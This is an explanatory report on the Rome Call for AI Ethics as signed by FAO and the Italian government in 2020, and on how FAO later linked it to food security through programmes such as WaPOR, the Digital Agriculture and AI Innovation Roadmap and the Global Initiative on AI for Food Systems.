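# FAO and the Italian Government in the Rome Call for AI Ethics

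## What FAO and Italy signed on 28 February 2020

The Rome Call for AI Ethics is a short declaration of principles for the design and use of artificial intelligence (AI). The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, drafted it and launched it in Rome on 28 February 2020. The five parties that signed that day included two public bodies, the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) and the Italian government. By signing, they made voluntary public promises with no legal force.

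Pope John Paul II founded the Academy in 1994 to study questions of medicine, law and human life, and for years it worked mainly on subjects such as abortion, euthanasia and stem cells. Its president, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, explained at the Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly* (2020) that it began working on technology in 2017, then on robotics in 2019 and AI in 2020. FAO, the UN agency for food and farming, is based in Rome. Its more than 190 member states set its programme and budget.

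Paglia signed for the Academy and Director-General Qu Dongyu for FAO. Paola Pisano, minister for technological innovation and digitalization, signed for Italy. The other two signatories were Brad Smith, president of Microsoft, and John Kelly III, executive vice-president of IBM.

### The day of the signing

The signing took place in the Auditorium Conciliazione, near St Peter's, at the close of a congress called "RenAIssance. For a Human-centric Artificial Intelligence". It followed two days in which the Academy's members had discussed AI, law and health among themselves. The organisers later collected the congress's main statements in Rome Call's *Speeches*. Cory Labrecque, a theologian and Academy member who was in the audience, lists the speakers in AI and Faith's *The Rome Call for AI Ethics* as Paglia, Smith, Kelly, Qu and David Sassoli, then president of the European Parliament. Smith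 and Kelly praised AI's promise and also raised its use in weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Qu spoke in the debate before the signing about digital farming and the gap in connectivity between rich and poor countries, according to FAO's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence's transformative power to make food systems more efficient* (2020).

Pope Francis had planned to receive the technology executives at the Vatican that morning and to give a speech that the organisers would stream to the hall. He was "slightly unwell", Reuters reported, and put off the day's official audiences, so Paglia read the speech for him. In the speech, *Meeting with the Participants in the Plenary Assembly of the Pontifical Academy*, Francis (2020) described the Call as "an important step" and greeted the head of FAO among the guests, but he did not mention food or farming. On the role of public authority,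 he argued that AI has a political dimension and that it is not enough to trust the moral sense of the people who build it.

Sassoli gave an address but did not sign, so the European Parliament took on no commitment through him. The Italian news site Quotidiano di Ragusa counted him among the signatories that same day, but Rome Call's official list, *The First Signatories*, names five others and notes his attendance separately.

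Italy signed the Call, but several accounts left it out or gave it a smaller role. Three days before the event, Paolo Benanti, a friar and member of the Academy, told a Holy See Press Office audience that IBM, Microsoft and the Academy would sign, and named no public body. The Wall Street Journal's *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics* (2020) also presented the two companies as the news. In his speech at the ceremony, Paglia (2020), in *2020 General Assembly of The Pontifical Academy for Life*, welcomed the companies, the European Parliament and FAO, but not the Italian government. The news agency Inter Press Service later described the Call as the work of four bodies "with the endorsement of the Italian government". Pisano's signature is not in doubt, because the organisers' own press release, Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022), lists her among the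 first signatories and gives her affiliation as the Italian government. But these accounts suggest that the organisers built the event around the Academy and the two companies, with the public bodies in a secondary role. Qu has said that FAO signed at the invitation of Pope Francis, according to DevelopmentAid's *FAO chief urges AI to serve rural communities and shared prosperity*.

### The text

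The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) is only a few pages long. It has an introduction and three parts, on ethics, education and rights, and the third part ends with a list of six principles. Paglia told the press that it was "not an official text of the Academy" and described it as a set of shared commitments that the Academy had proposed. Outside experts contributed to it. Krzysztof Trębski, a scholar at Trnava University, notes in *Ethical Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of the Catholic Church* (2025) that the philosopher Luciano Floridi took part directly and that his idea of explainability shaped the content.

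The ethics part of the Rome Call starts from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. According to the Call, technology is true progress only if it includes every human being, aims at the good of humankind and of each person, and cares for the planet. The Call also says that people must know when they are dealing with a machine. The education part covers schools and lifelong learning, including new curricula across the humanities and sciences, offline services for the elderly, and AI tools for people with disabilities. The rights part calls legal rules indispensable "in some cases" and asks for new ones for technologies that carry a higher risk to human rights, such as facial recognition.

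The section on rights also contains the most specific idea in the document, a "duty of explanation". This duty would let a person affected by an algorithm's decision learn the logic behind it, and would require the system's criteria, purpose and objectives to be understandable. The Rome Call does not adopt the duty, but states that it will be essential "to consider some form of" it. It does not specify who would owe the explanation or what would happen if none were given.

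The Rome Call gives governments and UN agencies a role a few lines later. It says that AI people can trust requires a consensus on which ethical principles to build in, among "political decision-makers, UN system agencies and other intergovernmental organisations", followed by researchers, academia and non-governmental organisations. Companies are missing from the list, although two of them were about to sign. This passage puts public bodies first, as parties to an agreement about what the companies should build, whereas the publicity put Microsoft and IBM first.

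The Rome Call uses the term "algor-ethics" for the ethical use of AI and defines it by its six principles. The Pontifical Academy for Life's brochure edition, *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2024), adds a one-line explanation of each principle.

| Principle | The 2020 text | The later gloss |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | AI systems must be explainable "in principle" | Everyone must be able to understand them |
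| Inclusion | Take everyone's needs into account, so that everyone can benefit and develop | Do not discriminate, because all people have equal dignity |
| Responsibility | Those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and transparently | Someone must always answer for what a machine does |
| Impartiality | Do not create bias or act on it | Do not follow or create biases |
| Reliability | AI systems must work reliably | AI must be reliable |
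| Security and privacy | Systems must work securely and respect users' privacy | The same |

Two of the glosses change the meaning of the 2020 text. The gloss on transparency is more demanding because it requires that everybody understand a system, not just that an engineer can explain it. The gloss on inclusion weakens the principle by keeping only the ban on discrimination. It omits a fair share in the benefits of AI, which is the part of the Call closest to a development agency's work.

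### Where food appears

The Rome Call uses the word "food" once. In the ethics section, the third requirement for true progress is care for the planet through "a highly sustainable approach", which includes using AI for "ensuring sustainable food systems" in the future. The document does not mention farmers, hunger, poverty or developing countries. The clause on food also comes under the heading of ecology, so a reader would think of food's environmental footprint before thinking of who gets to eat.

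FAO could reasonably claim some of the Rome Call's broader language as its own. The Call asks for attention to the most vulnerable in its introduction, forbids using AI to exploit them in its ethics part, and asks for rules that protect "the weak and the underprivileged" in its rights part. It mentions the environment in nearly every part. But this language is general, and the more specific passages concern other groups. "No one left behind", a phrase close to the UN's development slogan, appears as a motto for school curricula. The closest the Call comes to addressing the digital divide, the gap between people who have connectivity, devices and skills and people who do not, is a line about offline services for the elderly.

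Food and development are thus a minor theme of the document. FAO quoted the clause in its announcement, but an organisation with no interest in farming could sign the Call without giving the clause much attention.

### What a signature committed the two bodies to

The commitment in the text Qu and Pisano signed is mild. The sponsors "express their desire to work together", nationally and internationally, to promote algor-ethics as the six principles define it. Later summaries use stronger wording. In the 2024 brochure, the signatories "committed to request" AI that serves every person. In Rome Call's *The call*, on the initiative's website, they "commit to follow and comply with" the principles, which goes further than promoting them.

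On a narrow reading, FAO promised only to speak up for ethical AI among governments and partners. A broader reading would also cover FAO's own tools, because the responsibility principle applies to those who deploy AI as well as those who design it, and FAO was already analysing big data and satellite images. Italy had more to do, at least on paper, because new curricula and rules on facial recognition had to come from a state rather than from Microsoft or IBM. Pisano set a more modest aim that day. According to Quotidiano di Ragusa, she told reporters that the goal was to apply principles to companies working with the public administration, and to begin using AI inside it in an ethical and transparent way that respects privacy.

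The signing gave nobody the power to check compliance. The Pontifical Academy for Life's text has no terms on reporting, audit, sanctions or withdrawal. On the initiative's page for new members, Rome Call requires organisations to make concrete commitments, promote the principles, give the Call visibility and report on what they do. It does not require an outside audit, so signatories would be describing their own conduct. The page is undated, so it is unclear whether the first five signatories ever accepted those terms. In April 2021 Pope Francis set up the RenAIssance Foundation to support the Academy's work, but the tasks listed by the Holy See Press Office (2024) are to encourage research and collaboration and to spread the Call, not to police signatories. The Vatican could do little to enforce the Call anyway, since the Church can make regulations only in its own state, as a commentary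 from UPI (2020) observed.

The two officials probably signed without anyone seeking a vote, since a declaration that creates no legal duties doesn't need one. FAO's *Harnessing AI’s transformative power to make food systems more efficient* (2020) presents the organisation's signature as a personal act, with the words "FAO Director-General signs up", and doesn't mention a vote by member states. In its longer release that day, FAO did report political backing for a different project, a planned digital agriculture platform that 76 ministers had endorsed a few weeks earlier. Neither the organisers' press release nor the report in Quotidiano di Ragusa mentions a decision by the Italian cabinet or parliament. Filomena Maggino, an adviser to Prime Minister Giuseppe Conte, told reporters that parliament was receptive to the subject, but she spoke of suitable laws as something still to promote. The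 lack of any mention in press releases is only weak evidence that no vote took place.

### The case against voluntary declarations

The general objection to texts of this kind predates the Call. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) counted at least 84 public-private initiatives that had issued high-level principles, many of which borrow from medical ethics. He argued that principles work tolerably well in medicine because doctors share the aim of serving the patient, have long-standing professional norms and proven ways of turning principles into practice, and face legal and professional penalties. AI developers, he argued, lack all of these, so agreement on principles may hide political disagreement about what they mean. On the day of the signing, Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute, said in Axios' *Catholic leaders call for ethical guidelines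 around AI* (2020) that many organisations' guidelines were vague and that the field was falling into "ethics-washing".

Two Catholic scholars, John Slattery and Joseph Vukov, have since raised the objection against the Call itself. Writing in the magazine America in 2025, they describe its language as positive and generic, the sort most people can agree with, and find "little in the way of enforcement or accountability". Their example is Microsoft, which signed in 2020 and dismissed its whole AI ethics and society team in March 2023. The dismissal is good evidence that signing does not restrain a company when its priorities change. It can't show whether signing had any effect in the three years before, and it is weak evidence of how signing affects a UN agency or a ministry.

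The research director of AI and Faith, a group that studies AI ethics from religious perspectives, reviewed the Call's wording in the group's *AI and Ethics* and reached a similar verdict. The director found that the reliability principle is circular, that "explainable" itself needs explaining, and that signatories face no consequences for violating a principle. By contrast, guidelines from the European Commission's expert group cover audits and redress for people harmed by a system.

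Formal approval by states would probably not have answered the critics by itself. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, adopted a Recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and Trębski reports the same two complaints about it, that it is not binding and that its principles are too general to apply. Both complaints fit the Call at least as well, and states never voted on it.

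One defence of the Call is that its critics apply the wrong test. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) argues that the scholar Munn's charge, that AI principles are unenforced and too abstract to mean anything, is unfair to most such texts. On this view, the texts are meant to help a community bring AI and ethics closer together, and they can do that without working as engineering specifications. The Call's drafters do say that they are "searching for a language and solutions we can share". But if the Call is mainly a shared vocabulary, its backers can't also present it as a set of rules that signatories comply with, which is how the initiative's website now presents it.

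At the launch, before most of these critics had written, Paglia said in the Rome Call press release that the first signing was "not a culmination, but a starting point", and that it carried real costs for the industries that joined, in developing and distributing their products. His successor, Renzo Pegoraro, likewise said in the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025) that the point was to translate ethics into practice. Neither put a figure on the costs or named a product that a signatory had changed. The argument about costs also applies only to companies. FAO and the Italian government had no AI products to sell, so signing would burden them only if they chose to spend money, write rules or turn down a supplier because of it.

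## How FAO tied the Call to food security, 2020–2023

The Rome Call has only one clause on food, so FAO had to work out what AI ethics had to do with farming. Qu Dongyu began to do this at the signing ceremony, where, FAO reported that day, he called digitalization, big data and AI "sources of hope" for changing the world's food systems and said that digital agriculture would make the change possible. He then listed the people it would miss: six billion without broadband, four billion without internet, two billion without a mobile phone and 400 million without a signal. He also pointed to gaps between men and women, young and old, and rich and poor. The ethical problem he raised was therefore mostly unequal access. He said much less about biased or opaque algorithms, which take up more of the Call's text.

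### The connectivity figures

Qu's numbers were about four years old. Three of the four match the World Bank's *World Development Report 2016 main messages* (2016), and the fourth is close to the "almost half a billion" people without a mobile signal in the World Bank's *Digital Revolution Needs Offline Help to Realize Its Potential* (2016). By then, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, had newer estimates of 4.1 billion people online (*Measuring digital development*, 2019) and 3.6 billion offline (ITU, 2019). ITU later published a higher offline figure, so Qu's four billion was somewhat high but not badly wrong.

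The figure of six billion people without broadband was the most outdated. The World Bank had counted only fixed lines and 4G subscriptions, which gave about 1.1 billion users worldwide. By 2019 there were 83 mobile-broadband subscriptions, including 3G, for every 100 people. Even allowing for people with two subscriptions, it is hard to reach six billion without counting only fixed lines, which whole households usually share.

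| People without | Qu, February 2020 | ITU, 2019 | ITU (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 4 billion | 3.6 billion | 2 billion |
| Broadband | 6 billion | 83 mobile and 14.9 fixed subscriptions per 100 people | No comparable count |
| A mobile phone | 2 billion | 108 subscriptions per 100 people, which doesn't show how many people have none | 16% of people aged 10 and over |
| A mobile signal | 400 million | 3% of people, or about 230 million | 3% of people live beyond the reach of 3G |

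Measured from Qu's figure, the number of people offline has halved since he spoke. Those still offline are disproportionately the people FAO works for. In November 2026 ITU reported that 63% of rural people use the internet, compared with 82% of city dwellers, and that only 32% of people in low-income countries do. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income, three times the level ITU treats as affordable.

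Connection was also only part of the problem, according to the same World Bank report that Qu's figures resemble. The Bank argued that digital technology had brought smaller benefits than expected, even where it had spread quickly, because countries also needed competition between firms, workers with the right skills and institutions that answer to the public. This seriously qualifies Qu's hope, since a farmer with a phone and a good drought forecast still needs credit, seed and a buyer.

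### "AI, Food for All", 24 September 2020

Seven months after the signing, FAO, IBM, Microsoft and the Pontifical Academy for Life held a 90-minute online event called "AI, Food for All". Qu, Brad Smith, John Kelly and Archbishop Paglia spoke. The Italian government, the only other original signatory, had no speaker, and FAO (2020) did not list it among the Call's co-signers.

In *Save the Date International Conference* (2020), an announcement on the site of FIAMC, a Catholic doctors' federation, the organisers wrote that the event would lead to "a concrete AI project" by Microsoft, IBM, the Vatican and FAO in the food value chain. FAO mentioned no such project in its report of the event or in its release on the Call's first anniversary five months later.

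The speakers mostly offered forecasts. Smith said that AI tools could predict shortages and help prevent famines, and that the world had to extend internet access to the 40% of people who lacked it. Kelly made the only prediction with a timeframe. The organisers' record, Rome Call for AI Ethics' *AI, Food for All. Dialogue and Experiences International Conference September 24* (2020), quotes him as saying that "in the next five years" it would be possible to copy nature's way of turning nitrogen into nitrate-rich fertilizer, and so feed more people with less environmental damage. That period ended in September 2025, and FAO did not mention the fertilizer again in its later statements on the Call. Kelly also suggested that AI and blockchain, a shared digital ledger, could move food faster and reduce the roughly one trillion dollars' worth lost or wasted each year. Qu promised little from FAO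 beyond its existing work on AI tools and the planned digital agriculture platform. He told the "digital giants" that he expected them to help FAO's member countries and farmers.

The signatories went further than the Call's text in one respect, by recognising "the need to protect the rights of farmers and the knowledge that they possess", especially in developing countries. FAO linked this to the principles of transparency, inclusion and impartiality. But the signatories did not explain what protection would involve, such as whether a farmer could stop a company from using data about a field, or ask for payment. They directed their practical requests to governments, urging them to invest in people's skills and adopt policies that reduce exclusion. This partly addressed the World Bank's point about skills and regulation.

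Paglia was the only speaker to question whether more technology would be good for the people it reached. He warned that using "clearly Western technologies" to grow and process food affects other peoples' food cultures, and said, "We must feed everyone, but not everyone must necessarily eat the same things." He wanted designers to protect biological diversity from the first stages of their work. According to the Vatican News reporter Gomes (2020), in *Vatican*, Paglia also credited AI with better storage, less waste and easier access to markets, but warned that mass data collection could expose people to unacceptable testing and push the weakest aside. Neither account includes an example of a food culture that AI had harmed, so his warning is best read as caution about future systems.

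### WaPOR: growth per drop

FAO presented two of its own systems at the event as good practice. One was WaPOR, a public database that estimates how much plant growth the land in Africa and the Near East produces per unit of water consumed. FAO's *WaPOR Database methodology* (2018) describes the calculation for 100-by-100-metre squares of land.

The estimate of water use starts from energy. It takes a known amount of heat to evaporate a litre of water, so a model that tracks how much solar energy a field receives, and how much of it warms the soil and the air, can work out how much is left to evaporate water. WaPOR's model, ETLook, does this with the Penman–Monteith equation, a standard formula that also allows for wind and for how dry the air is. It solves the equation once for the soil and once for the leaves. To divide the sunlight between them, it uses satellite measurements of greenness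 to estimate the leaf area, *L*, above each square metre of ground. The energy that reaches the soil is then

*R*(soil) = *R* × e^(−*aL*)

where *R* is the net energy arriving and *a* is a constant for how quickly leaves block light. The leaves take the rest. The model adds the rain that evaporates straight off the leaves, and the total is evapotranspiration, in millimetres of water.

The model estimates plant growth from absorbed sunlight. Plants can use about 48% of the energy in sunlight, and satellites show what share of that the vegetation absorbs. The model multiplies the absorbed energy by an efficiency, in kilograms of dry plant matter per gigajoule, and adjusts for temperature, dry soil and the energy plants use to stay alive. If a hectare of crops receives 200 gigajoules of sunlight in a day and absorbs 60% of the usable part, it absorbs 57.6 gigajoules. At WaPOR's general cropland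 efficiency of 2.49, that produces about 143 kilograms of dry matter before the adjustments. The model adds up the daily growth over the growing season and counts 65% of the total as growth above ground.

Water productivity is the ratio of the two results:

water productivity = above-ground biomass ÷ evapotranspiration

If a field grows 12,000 kilograms of biomass per hectare on 600 millimetres of water, it uses 6,000 cubic metres per hectare, because one millimetre over a hectare is 10 cubic metres. Its water productivity is therefore 2 kilograms per cubic metre. FAO observed values between 0 and 6 in the region. WaPOR also has a net version, which divides by only the water that passed through the plants. If that was 450 of the 600 millimetres, the net figure is about 2.7. An irrigation manager can see from a wide gap between the two figures that a lot of water is evaporating without feeding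 the crop.

A farmer would want to know more than the result shows. The growth formula leaves out pests, plant diseases and poor soil nutrition, although FAO argues that their effects eventually appear in the greenness readings. Biomass also has to be converted to yield, and Water-PIP, a project that wrote a guide to using the data, lists the field measurements this requires, including the share of the plant that people harvest. In the version covering the whole region, each square was about 250 metres wide, or roughly six hectares, far too coarse to show a one-hectare plot.

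Paglia's concern applies here, though nobody seems to have raised this at the event. WaPOR doesn't recommend crops, but it counts a kilogram of dry matter the same whether it comes from a local grain or an imported one. A ministry that treated the ratio as a target could end up favouring crops that produce the most dry matter per unit of water over those that local people eat.

### The drought index

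The other system was the Agricultural Stress Index System (ASIS), which warns governments early of farmland that is probably short of water. It also relies on satellite measurements of greenness. FAO notes that WaPOR's method for finding growing seasons came from work on ASIS, where the software searched three years of readings, in ten-day steps, for the points at which vegetation starts to grow, peaks and dies back. Knowing the season matters because brown land after harvest is not a sign of drought. ASIS produces a quick-look indicator of where drought is likely, at global, regional or national level. Countries can run their own version and add local knowledge, which makes it more precise than the global one, according to Rome Call for AI Ethics.

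### Were these systems AI, and did the Call change them?

The organisers described ASIS at the event as an "expert system", a program that imitates specialists' analysis. Expert systems are an old branch of AI, and in their classic form they apply rules written by people and do not learn from data. WaPOR is further from what most people now mean by AI. Its main results come from equations for physics and plant growth, some of which date from the 1960s and 1970s. It uses machine learning in one supporting part, the land-cover map, which feeds into the estimates of water use and growth. Random Forest, a method that combines the results of many decision trees, learns from labelled examples to distinguish irrigated cropland from rain-fed cropland, forest and other land cover.

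So the two examples were easy cases for the Call. A system that is mostly a set of published equations easily meets the requirement that AI be explainable "in principle." Neither example raised the problems that led people to write AI principles, such as a bank or government making an opaque decision about a particular person.

Both systems are also older than the Call. According to IHE Delft's *FAO*, the company eLEAF developed the model underlying WaPOR in 2010, and FAO launched a trial version of WaPOR in April 2017 and the first full version in June 2018. ASIS existed by 2016. FAO presented both systems as examples of good practice, not as results of signing the Call.

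The known later changes to WaPOR have explanations other than the Call, though some changes could still have come from it. According to FAO, the Dutch water institute IHE Delft independently assessed the database by comparing its data layers with one another and with outside sources, including ground measurements. FAO used findings of this kind to improve version 2, which it launched in June 2019, eight months before the signing, according to its *Land, soil and water*. FAO's *WaPOR V2 quality assessment* (2020) examined the water and growth estimates in that version. The European Space Agency then paid for a comparison between ETLook and a rival model, and for a test of whether Europe's Copernicus satellites could supply the data instead, both reported in its *ET4FAO Final Report* (2023). FAO developed version 3 after the Call with Dutch government money, and the changes it lists are technical,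 such as sharper thermal images and a new calculation of how air carries off moisture.

This sort of checking fits the Call's reliability principle, but FAO was doing it before the Call existed. Its earlier work also fit the principles of impartiality and inclusion. In 2018 FAO warned that too many training examples of one kind of land would skew the map, and it trained the software separately for each ecological zone to account for differences across Africa. It also gave each part of the map a quality score and cautioned that heavy cloud made central Africa less reliable. The data had been open to anyone since the launch. Neither system visibly changed because of the Call's six principles.

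### The anniversary and the interfaith signing

Qu sounded more confident after the Call's first year. In February 2020 he had said that AI "needs to be" transparent, inclusive, socially beneficial and accountable. On the first anniversary, in FAO (2021), he said that "we use ethical AI in our work" and that FAO was fully committed to the Call. He argued that feeding about 10 billion people by 2050 would require different food systems, with AI playing a key role, and that everyone had a right to "reap the digital dividend".

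Qu did not name a system or explain what made FAO's AI ethical. IBM's research director, Dario Gil, was more specific in the same release, listing risk assessments, a central governance framework and software toolkits, though this was also a signatory's description of itself. A few days later, Mario Lubetkin, an assistant director-general at FAO, reported Qu's claim in a weaker form, writing in *The Ethics of AI to Ensure Food Security and Development* (2021) that FAO "seeks the promotion of ethics in artificial intelligence". This is closer to what the Call commits a signatory to do and easier to defend on the evidence.

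Food had almost disappeared from discussion of the Call by 10 January 2023, when Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it at the Vatican. Chief Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, of the Council of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel, and Sheikh Al Mahfoudh Bin Bayyah, of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, took part. Pope Francis spoke about asylum seekers and said that nobody should let an algorithm decide a person's life and fate. Paglia hoped that the joint signature would raise awareness of AI ethics in education, health, social equality and law. FAO sent its chief economist, Máximo Torero. In his statement in FAO's *AI Ethics* (2023), he said FAO was "honoured" to be among the first signatories and congratulated the religious leaders on their support, but did not mention farming or hunger.

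## FAO's AI programmes for farmers and the dispute over who benefits

Meanwhile, FAO was building digital programmes for farmers. Three of them help test whether the Rome Call shaped its work: the International Platform for Digital Food and Agriculture, the Digital Agriculture and AI Innovation Roadmap, and the Global Initiative on AI for Agrifood Systems. FAO and its partners cite the Call in the documents introducing the Roadmap, but not in those introducing the other two.

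### The International Platform

The Platform is older than the Call. In January 2019, ministers from 74 countries at the Global Forum for Food and Agriculture, a yearly conference in Berlin, asked FAO to design an "International Digital Council for Food and Agriculture". FAO finished the concept a year later, and ministers at the next forum welcomed it on 18 January 2020, six weeks before the signing in Rome. FAO has given three different counts of those ministers. It said 76 on the day it signed the Call, but its release from Berlin, which survives in IASVN's *Agriculture ministers meeting in Berlin welcomes the FAO-designed concept* (2020), gives 71, and its note to its governing council, *International Platform for Digital Food and Agriculture*, gives 72.

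According to the note, officials who worked on the digital economy, at ITU for example, did not discuss farming, and FAO saw "no link" between their meetings and those on food. The Platform was meant to bring the two groups together, collect evidence on benefits and risks, and write voluntary guidelines for governments. FAO also proposed dropping the word "Council" because "platform" better described a forum for sharing information.

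Under FAO's *Terms of Reference of the International Platform for Digital Food and Agriculture* (2020), 27 officials and experts from member states would make the decisions, and a committee of 13 would supply the analysis. Nine of the committee's seats would go to international organisations and one each to farmers' organisations, companies, civil society and researchers. Anyone could join an online forum, and three staff in the chief economist's office would run the Platform. Money would come from voluntary contributions, but FAO gave no figure. In the comments that FAO (2020) collected from member states that September, one government was still waiting for the funding plan, and Australia asked how the Platform would "maximise output while minimising input". An IBM representative told a meeting that the company, which had signed the Call with FAO, was eager to contribute, according to Agriculture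 Post's *FAO’s International Platform for Digital Food and Agriculture to advance farming sector*.

Neither the note nor the terms of reference mention the Rome Call, although FAO published the terms only weeks after Qu had promoted the Platform at "AI, Food for All", an event for the Call's signatories. FAO instead justified the Platform by citing the UN Secretary-General's strategy on new technologies and his plans for digital cooperation.

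FAO planned to send the final terms to its Council in spring 2021. The Platform is hard to trace after that. A later summary of a project partly funded by Germany still referred to the Platform's "proposed role". FAO's more recent accounts of its AI work don't mention it. The Platform probably never became the working body that the ministers had asked for, though its absence from recent accounts doesn't prove this.

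### The Roadmap

FAO cited the Call in an annex on AI for its governing bodies, written after its 2023 science forum. *Scaling up digital solutions for the sustainable transformation of agrifood systems* describes FAO as "fully committed" to the Call and also lists the UN system's 2022 principles for the ethical use of AI. But the five principles FAO adopts there are inclusive growth, respect for human rights and diversity, transparency, robustness and accountability. These follow the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, almost heading for heading. They overlap with the Call's six principles, but FAO probably did not take them from the Call.

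The Roadmap grew out of a dialogue that FAO held on 28–30 April 2025, and FAO presented it at a workshop that summer, according to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*. FAO's *Digital Agriculture and AI Innovation Roadmap* describes it as a three-year action plan. FAO wants it to replace scattered pilot projects with tools that many countries can reuse.

The Roadmap offers four services. A start-up with an app that recognises coffee disease from photographs, for example, could check its plans against FAO's governance guidance, then use a "sandbox" of shared toolkits to test whether the idea works. An online portal would help it find agronomists to review the app. A national or regional innovation hub would arrange field trials and introduce the start-up to officials and investors. Coffee is one of the four uses Qu has named for the Roadmap, along with advice to farmers, horticulture and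 soil management.

FAO's *Digital Agriculture and AI Innovation* describes the services as guided by the organisation's own standards and "inspired by" the Rome Call as an "ethical north star". This is the clearest trace of the Call in any FAO programme, but it is harder to say what the Call changed. The Roadmap's first product, an AI governance toolkit, covers accountability, equity, efficiency, security and data stewardship. Accountability and security come directly from the Call's list, and equity is close to its principles of inclusion and impartiality. Efficiency is not in the Call, and FAO's summary of the toolkit omits transparency, the Call's first principle.

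FAO's summary of the Roadmap includes no budget or field results, and the web page says only that "multiple partners" are developing projects. In October 2026, Vincent Martin, who directs FAO's Office of Innovation, still described the link to the Call as future work. In El Pregonero's *IA y agricultura, una contribución a la lucha contra el hambre* (2026), a Vatican News interview, he said that FAO's response "will be" to turn the principles into concrete action through the Roadmap.

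### The Global Initiative

The Global Initiative deals mainly with technical standards. Farm software from different makers often can't exchange data, so a program that predicts yields may be unable to use a drone's images. ITU and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, a German research centre, launched the initiative in July 2025 to tackle this, with FAO, the World Food Programme (WFP) and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD) as partners. Its chair, Sebastian Bosse, works at the institute. According to Fraunhofer HHI's *Launch of the Global Initiative on AI for Food Systems*, the initiative will promote AI along the food chain, share knowledge, build partnerships and test applications in real conditions. It builds on an open data platform that researchers have already used in Germany to detect disease and estimate yields, and are now testing with smallholders in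 India. Those projects began before the initiative, so it can't be credited with any results from them.

FAO hosted the first meeting of the Global Initiative on AI for Food Systems in Rome on 18 June 2026, almost a year after the initiative's launch. The agenda was still preliminary. ITU's invitation to members, *First Meeting of the Global Initiative on AI for Food Systems* (2026), lists goals that include agreeing on the initiative's scope and choosing pilots. ITU opened participation to anyone, free of charge, and cited no ethical standard. The Rome Call appears only in work that preceded the initiative. According to ITU's *Digital Agriculture*, an earlier ITU–FAO group on digital agriculture, whose work the initiative continues, analysed the Call alongside the EU's AI Act in a report on ethics and law.

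| Programme | Origin | Published budget | Output so far | Ethical or policy texts cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Platform | Ministers' request, January 2019 | None; voluntary contributions | Terms of reference | UN strategies on technology and digital cooperation |
| Roadmap | FAO dialogue, April 2025 | None | AI governance toolkit | Rome Call and FAO's own guidance |
| Global Initiative | Launch, July 2025 | None | First meeting, June 2026 | WFP's Global AI Strategy; no ethical standard |

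None of these documents mentions UNESCO's Recommendation. The Platform's terms predate the Recommendation and the UN system's AI principles, but the other two programmes came years after both.

### Qu and the Pope in 2026

Qu varied how much he said about the Call according to his audience. FAO (2024) reported only a general reference to "ethical principles" when he spoke to G7 business leaders in Rome in May 2024. In *AI for Good Summit Statement*, delivered at ITU's AI summit in Geneva, Qu (2025) recalled that FAO had joined the Call "together with the Holy See, Microsoft and IBM", again without listing Italy.

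Qu gave the Call more weight on 25 May 2026, when he spoke at the Pontifical Academy for Life's symposium at the Lateran Palace in Rome. The same day, Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching. *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) is about AI, and the Pope dated it 15 May, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's letter on industrial labour. Qu drew a parallel between the upheavals of AI and industrialisation. According to Farming News' *FAO Director-General calls for AI’s transformative power*, he said FAO had been "honoured" to sign in 2020 and summed up the Call as a commitment to respect humankind, protect the vulnerable and safeguard the planet. He also warned that the digital divide would widen unless AI served rural people, and added that "we cannot eat AI". He linked the Roadmap to FAO's slogan about better production, nutrition, environment and life. He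 credited the Call with an early commitment to ethics but did not credit it with any particular project.

The Pope and Qu both wanted technology to reach the poor, but the Pope was more critical on World Food Day, 16 October 2026. In a statement read out by another speaker, he objected to how the world distributes food. He called for a "new global food order" in which technology is reconciled with wisdom, and said it was "intolerable" in an age of such technology that bread should be a privilege. Qu's complaint was about how the world distributes innovation. He said that the gap between what science can do and what reaches farmers remained too wide, and that the best solutions come from working with the people who use them, according to FAO's *World Food Day 2026* (2026).

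### Who gains, and who keeps the data

Critics doubt that wider access will be enough. They fear that digital farming rewards farms that already have land, machines and credit, while technology companies collect the data. In 2026 Sofía Monsalve Suárez of FIAN International, which campaigns for the right to food, made this case against FAO itself in *Seeing Everything from Nowhere*. Monsalve Suárez accepts that FAO's 2022 data policy has sound rules for personal data, but sees a gap in how it handles data about farming, such as what a family plants and how it keeps livestock. One such fact identifies nobody, but several together can identify a particular farm. On a small farm they may also reveal traditional knowledge. A company that gathers enough of this data could use it to influence prices, develop products to sell back to farmers, or tie them to its software. Monsalve Suárez asked FAO's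 legal and data protection offices whether the policy covers such data, but neither clarified this.

FAO and its fellow signatories had endorsed this protection in September 2020, when they recognised a need to protect farmers' rights and knowledge. Monsalve Suárez found no FAO document that explicitly protects the rights of peasants, women, workers or Indigenous Peoples in digital projects. On its digital agriculture web page, FAO promises to help countries write rules "protecting farmers' rights and data sovereignty", but this is advice for governments and doesn't settle what FAO's own partners may do with a farmer's data.

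Her other main criticism is of FAO's reliance on American cloud companies. FAO uses Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and does not disclose the contracts. She argues that countries under US sanctions could lose access to FAO's tools. Microsoft and FAO both signed the Call, but its transparency principle applies to AI systems and would not require either to publish a contract.

FAO partly answered Monsalve Suárez. It said that the software in Open Foris, its set of land-monitoring tools, is open source, that the satellite data is public and that users own whatever they enter. That is a good reply for those tools, but it leaves the wider policy unclear. Her claim that FAO's digital tools serve multinational agribusiness better than small producers is less well supported, because her study examined how FAO designed the tools and did not investigate their effects on farms.

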